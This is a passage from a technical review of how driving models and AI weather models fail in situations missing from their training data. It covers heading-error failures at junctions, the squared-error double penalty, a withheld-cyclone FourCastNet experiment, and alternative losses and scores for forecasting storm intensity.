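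To find out why the turns failed, Gao and colleagues first rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered a junction. Three models then failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had previously passed, but only when the car was rotated towards one side, which differed between models. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused only one failure in 176 runs. The researchers then rotated the plans for 71 failed turns to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees. This fixed 36 of the turns, while rotations of the same size in a random direction fixed 3. In many of the failures, then, the model had planned roughly the right turn but hadn't corrected a small heading error of its own.

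Overall closed-loop scores can hide such failures too. On HUGSIM, garage and WA-JEPA both scored 0.46, but garage passed 51 per cent of the turns and WA-JEPA passed 68 per cent. The overall score depends mostly on how a model reacts to vehicles that the simulator adds. Bench2Drive also rates comfort, and *Comfortably Stuck* questions whether comfort checks designed for another kind of test still measure the same thing in a closed-loop test. The check it describes measures acceleration, turning and jerk, which are all zero for a car that has stopped and can't start again.

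The software that converts a model's plans into steering also affects which turns fail. HUGSIM's 99 turns come from only 22 places, so most differences between models on HUGSIM's turns could be due to chance.

### Training on the car's own mistakes

A model that fails in positions missing from human recordings can be trained on the positions it reaches by itself. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, let a model follow its own predictions for two seconds at a time in simulation, then trained it to return to the human path from wherever it ended up. This reduced collisions by up to 27.0 per cent on nuScenes and 79.5 per cent at busy junctions in another dataset.

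Gao and colleagues used a similar method, called DAgger, to adapt an open-source model designed only to keep a car in its lane. Training on human recordings raised its pass rate on AlpaSim turns from 19.0 to 50.9 per cent. They then let it drive, labelled each position it reached with a route back to the human's path, and trained it on those examples. With this training and added rules for controlling speed, its pass rate reached 75.9 per cent. Leaving out the examples from its own driving lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points on each of the three simulators. Removing the speed rules made no clear difference on the turns.

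Training the model on examples in which researchers pushed the car off course was less useful. After this extra training, it completed 23 of 27 AlpaSim turns in which they pushed it, compared with 14 for a model trained equally long without such examples. But it did no better on undisturbed turns, and it did worse on HUGSIM. It had learned to correct its position partly by following the navigation route, which on Odyssey can lie metres away from the lane. Of 12 Odyssey turns that it had driven cleanly before the extra training, it now drove only 2 cleanly. When the researchers supplied a route that matched the lane, it drove 11 cleanly.

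## Weather models and storms outside the training data

A weather model can't change the weather, so it has to forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data only when the atmosphere produces one. A driving model's mistakes, by contrast, can take the car into positions its training data don't cover.

Weather services traditionally calculate forecasts from the physics of the atmosphere, an approach called numerical weather prediction. AI models such as GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet instead learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. They typically take the state of the atmosphere on a global grid, predict the state six hours later, and repeat this to forecast ten days or more. Developers usually train these models to minimise mean squared error. They compare the models by root mean squared error (RMSE) and a correlation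 score, both averaged over the globe. People facing a dangerous storm need to know its path and strength, which neither score measures separately.

### The double penalty

Take a row of ten grid cells with a storm of height 10 in cell 3 and nothing in the others.

| Forecast | Total squared error | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Height 10 in cell 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Height 5 in cell 3 | 25 | 1 |
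| No storm | 100 | undefined |
| Height 20 in cell 3 | 100 | 1 |
| Height 10 in cell 4 | 200 | −0.11 |
| Height 10 in cell 9 | 200 | −0.11 |

A forecast storm in cell 4 adds 100 to the error for missing the storm in cell 3, and another 100 for predicting one where there is none. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Forecasting no storm costs only 100, although a storm one cell out would be a far more useful warning. The error is also the same for cells 4 and 9, because squared error, like box overlap, ignores distance once the forecast and the truth no longer overlap. (Real storms cover many cells, so a slightly misplaced one usually overlaps the truth and scores better than a distant one.)

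The double penalty affects training as well as testing. Suppose that, given a model's inputs, the storm is equally likely to be in cell 3 or cell 4. If the model forecasts the full storm in one of them, its error is 0 half the time and 200 the other half, an average of 100. If it forecasts a height of 5 in both cells, its error is always 50. With five equally likely cells, the best forecast is a height of 2 in each. Squared-error training therefore favours a broad, weak storm that never occurs, and the forecast storm gets weaker as its position becomes less certain.

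Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, express this as a formula. Let the true values have a standard deviation of 1, the forecast a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between them be ρ. The expected error is then

$$\text{MSE} = \sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho,$$

which is lowest when σ equals ρ. If ρ is 0.6, a forecast with realistic variation has an error of 0.8, and reducing its variation by 40 per cent lowers the error to 0.64.

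Small features are usually harder to predict than large ones, so training makes the model smooth them most. In GraphCast's five-day forecasts, features shorter than about 1,250 km had lost more than a quarter of their energy, although the model's grid points are about 28 km apart. This affects a cyclone's strength much more than its track, because wind patterns thousands of kilometres across steer the storm.

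Correlation can't detect the weakening, because it divides out the size of the variation, as cosine similarity does. A forecast with a correlation of 0.6 keeps that score if every departure from the average shrinks to a tenth of its size.

### A model that had never seen a strong cyclone

A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but so rare that the historical record has no example. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong cyclones from FourCastNet's training data to test whether a model can forecast such events. They measured strength by the air pressure at the storm's centre, which is lower in stronger cyclones. In ERA5, pressures below 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly correspond to Categories 3 to 5 on the hurricane scale, and pressures below 970 hPa to Category 5.

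| Version | Data removed from 1979–2015 | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Fairly good, but somewhat weak |
| Rand | A random quarter, keeping all strong cyclones | About as good as Full |
| noTC | Every time with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics, also a quarter | Far too weak |
| noWP | The same, but only for the Western Pacific | Better than noTC, mostly worse than Full |
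| noNA | The same, but only for the North Atlantic | Better than noTC, worse than Full |

The researchers trained each version five times from different random starting points, making 25 models. They tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with 51 slightly different starting conditions for each storm. (One of the 20 never happened. According to the study's *Supporting Information* (2025), an error in ERA5's physical model created it. It is still a fair test here, since all the versions were trained and tested on ERA5.)

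In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. In almost all the Full and Rand forecasts, its pressure fell below 970 hPa, but about a day late. In every noTC forecast, the storm weakened at first, then strengthened so slowly that its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Forecasters relying on noTC would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and had no sign that the forecast was wrong.

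The other storms followed the same pattern. When forecasts began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, noTC predicted some strengthening, but the strengthening slowed sharply near 988 hPa and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. In forecasts that began a day after that point, noTC predicted that the storm would weaken. A few individual forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable. Rand had as little training data as noTC and did about as well as Full, so the missing storms caused the failure, not the smaller dataset.

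The usual scores didn't reveal the failure. Full, Rand and noTC had similar RMSE and correlation scores, globally and in the tropics. They also forecast weak cyclones and the tracks of Category 5 cyclones about equally well. Averaging explains much of this, because cyclones occupy only about 0.5 per cent of the grid points in global climate simulations (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, 2026). If squared error were the same everywhere and then doubled at those points, the global RMSE would rise by only 0.25 per cent. Scoring the central pressure of the strongest storms separately exposed the failure, but this requires strong storms in the test data.

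### What transferred between oceans

The versions trained without strong cyclones from only one ocean basin did much better in that basin than noTC. They predicted strengthening for every storm tested, and pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, noWP did about as well as Full. This surprised Sun and colleagues, because the inputs implicitly contain the location, so a model could have learned that strong cyclones occur only in certain places.

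Low pressure alone was not enough for this transfer, since the noTC data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts, and their winds can be light even where the pressure is low. Heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, and their winds peak near the centre. The model seems to need examples of a similar kind of storm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines whether a model can forecast a regional extreme, such as Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, by learning from similar events elsewhere.

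In real cyclones, the wind around the centre approximately balances the pressure gradient. Full and noTC both broke this balance to a similar extent within about 200 km of the centre, yet Full forecast the storms much better, so a missing physical constraint doesn't explain the difference between them either. Adding the balance to the training loss might make forecasts more realistic without helping with unseen storms. Giving rare storms more weight in the loss can't help if the data contain none. Sun and colleagues consider it more promising to add strong storms simulated by physical models to the training data.

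The experiment tested one fairly early model and one kind of extreme event. Sun and colleagues expect similar models to share the weakness because they learn in the same way, but acknowledge that other kinds of extreme weather need their own tests.

### Changing the loss

The smoothing that squared error causes is easier to fix than missing data. Subich and colleagues split each weather map into waves of different lengths. For each wavelength, let a be the amplitude of the forecast, b the true amplitude, and c the coherence, which measures how well the forecast and true waves line up. Squared error and their modified spherical harmonic loss are then

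$$\text{MSE}=\sum\big[(a-b)^2+2ab(1-c)\big],$$

$$\text{modified loss}=\sum\big[(a-b)^2+2\max(a^2,b^2)(1-c)\big].$$

Under squared error, a model can reduce the second term by lowering a, which weakens the forecast. The modified loss removes this incentive. If b is 1 and c is 0.6, lowering a from 1 to 0.6 reduces the squared error from 0.8 to 0.64 but raises the modified loss from 0.8 to 0.96.

The researchers fine-tuned GraphCast with this loss for about 26 GPU-days, whereas training a model of similar size from scratch takes about a GPU-year. They report that its effective resolution improved from 1,250 to 160 km, but the two figures use different criteria. The first is the scale at which the original model had lost a quarter of the energy, and the second is the scale at which the fine-tuned model began to produce too much energy.

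The results for real storms are clearer. In forecasts started between June and September 2022, the original GraphCast made cyclones too weak, especially at longer lead times. The fine-tuned version removed this bias relative to the analysis data it was trained on, although storms in those data were also weaker than observed. Fine-tuning did not change the errors in storm position. Both versions placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position five days ahead, but the original made it unrealistically weak. Subich and colleagues have not shown that the new loss helps with conditions outside the training data.

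*FastNet* (Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of this loss to a model with a coarser grid of about 100 km. The model's RMSE was a few per cent higher than when it was trained with squared error, but it kept much more small-scale detail and produced stronger winds for Hurricane Ian. The storm's predicted central pressure was still too high, probably because of the coarse grid.

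Dunstan and colleagues also changed how the loss measures wind errors. Models usually predict wind as east-west and north-south components, so when the direction is uncertain, a model can lower its error by reducing the speed. For example, if the true wind is 20 metres per second and the forecast direction is 60 degrees off, the squared error is 400 at the correct speed but only 300 at half that speed. They therefore scored speed and direction separately and gave speed five times the weight of direction. Wind speeds became more realistic, but the model still predicted too few of the very highest speeds, and its directions were less accurate in strong winds.

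A third change, scoring how sharply each quantity varies from place to place, removed a false honeycomb pattern from the forecasts. Used alone, this change raised RMSE, and in one example the forecast moved a storm too far west and incurred the double penalty. But a model trained with both this change and the modified spherical harmonic loss had about the same squared error as the ordinary model. Models with nearly equal squared error can therefore differ considerably in how realistic their forecasts are.

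### Forecasting several possible storms

A probabilistic model avoids the smoothing by producing an ensemble, a set of different forecasts for the same period. Developers can train such a model with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If X and X′ are two independent forecasts from the ensemble and y is the true value, the score at each grid cell is

$$\text{CRPS}=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|.$$

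Under CRPS, where lower is better, full-strength storms now score better than a blurred one. Suppose again that the storm is equally likely to be in cell 3 or cell 4. If half of the ensemble's forecasts put a full-strength storm in cell 3 and the other half put it in cell 4, the total CRPS is 5. If every forecast puts a height of 5 in both cells, the total is 10.

This loss also allows ties, because it scores each cell separately and can't penalise impossible combinations of storms. An ensemble in which a quarter of the forecasts contain two storms, a quarter contain none and half contain one would also score 5, as long as each cell has a storm in half of the forecasts.

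In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) combined this kind of training with better data on storm strength. Global weather data on a 28 km grid is too coarse to resolve a cyclone's strongest winds, so they also trained their model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The model predicts each storm's position, maximum wind and size directly.

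In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, WeatherNext Cyclones had an average track error of 230 km after five days, compared with 335 km for GenCast, an earlier probabilistic AI model, and 370 km for the leading physics-based ensemble, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Its three-day forecasts of maximum wind were 3.75 knots (about 7 km/h) more accurate than those of HAFS, a high-resolution American model designed for cyclones. It also cut the CRPS for intensity by more than half at many lead times, compared with the European ensemble and with GenCast after a correction for weak winds. However, a consensus of conventional forecasts predicted intensity better than WeatherNext Cyclones at long lead times, and adding the AI model to that consensus reduced the intensity error by 6 per cent on average.

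This is strong evidence that better training targets can correct much of the weakness in predicted storms. Alet and colleagues also say that the database effectively bypasses the scarcity of extreme events. The database supplies more information about strong storms that have happened, but the study didn't withhold those storms from training, so it doesn't show that the model could forecast a storm stronger than any it had learned from.

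### Separating location from intensity

Chalumeau and colleagues compared three recent probabilistic AI models with the European ensemble on 178 cyclones from 2021–2023 and 2025. They used different models and reference data for the two periods. They scored location forecasts by how much probability each ensemble placed around the storm's true position. In 2025, 41 storms had enough usable tracks. FGN, which uses the same probabilistic method as WeatherNext Cyclones, beat the European ensemble on about 90 per cent of these storms, and GenCast beat it on 78 per cent. The benchmark included only cyclones that formed, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

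To compare where models placed strong winds without penalising forecasts that made them too weak, the researchers marked the windiest tenth of each model's own forecast values and the windiest tenth of the reference map. They measured how well the marked areas overlapped and how far apart they were. In the ten-cell row, this would mark only the storm's cell. The half-height storm in cell 3 would get a perfect score for location, while the storms in cells 4 and 9 would be one and six cells off. The method therefore distinguishes forecasts that squared error scores equally. FGN did best at nearly all lead times, followed by GenCast and then the European ensemble.

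FGN and GenCast still underestimated peak winds by similar amounts at short and intermediate lead times, even though FGN had the better CRPS. The European ensemble's average peak wind was within 10 per cent of the reference, but the reference comes from the same centre's forecasting system. In the 2021–2023 tests, GenCast had a lower CRPS around cyclones than FourCastNet 3 but underestimated peak winds more. Even a score restricted to the area around a storm can therefore hide an intensity error.

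Chalumeau and colleagues caution that forecasting storms that are too weak doesn't by itself prove that a model generally fails to represent cyclones. FGN and GenCast reproduced the relationship between wind and pressure well, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. FGN did so even though its loss scores each variable and grid cell separately. The weakness may come partly from the training targets, because ERA5 itself underestimates cyclones' maximum winds. Both models trained first on ERA5 and then on newer data with stronger storms, but the intensities they forecast stayed closer to ERA5's. This doesn't prove that ERA5 caused the bias, but the success of WeatherNext Cyclones with observed wind speeds makes that explanation more plausible.

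AI weather models sometimes get a storm's location wrong, and they don't always underestimate intensity. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than numerical models overall, but did poorly on rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied the conditions around ten Oklahoma tornadoes and found that one model, FuXi, overestimated some of the quantities that favour tornadoes. The paper also cites a 2026 comparison in which a physics-based model beat several AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

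None of these evaluations repeats the withheld-cyclone experiment on a newer model, so they leave open whether probabilistic training helps a model with a storm stronger than any in its training data. Repeating the experiment would take a lot of computation, since each of the 25 FourCastNet models took about a week to train on four GPUs.
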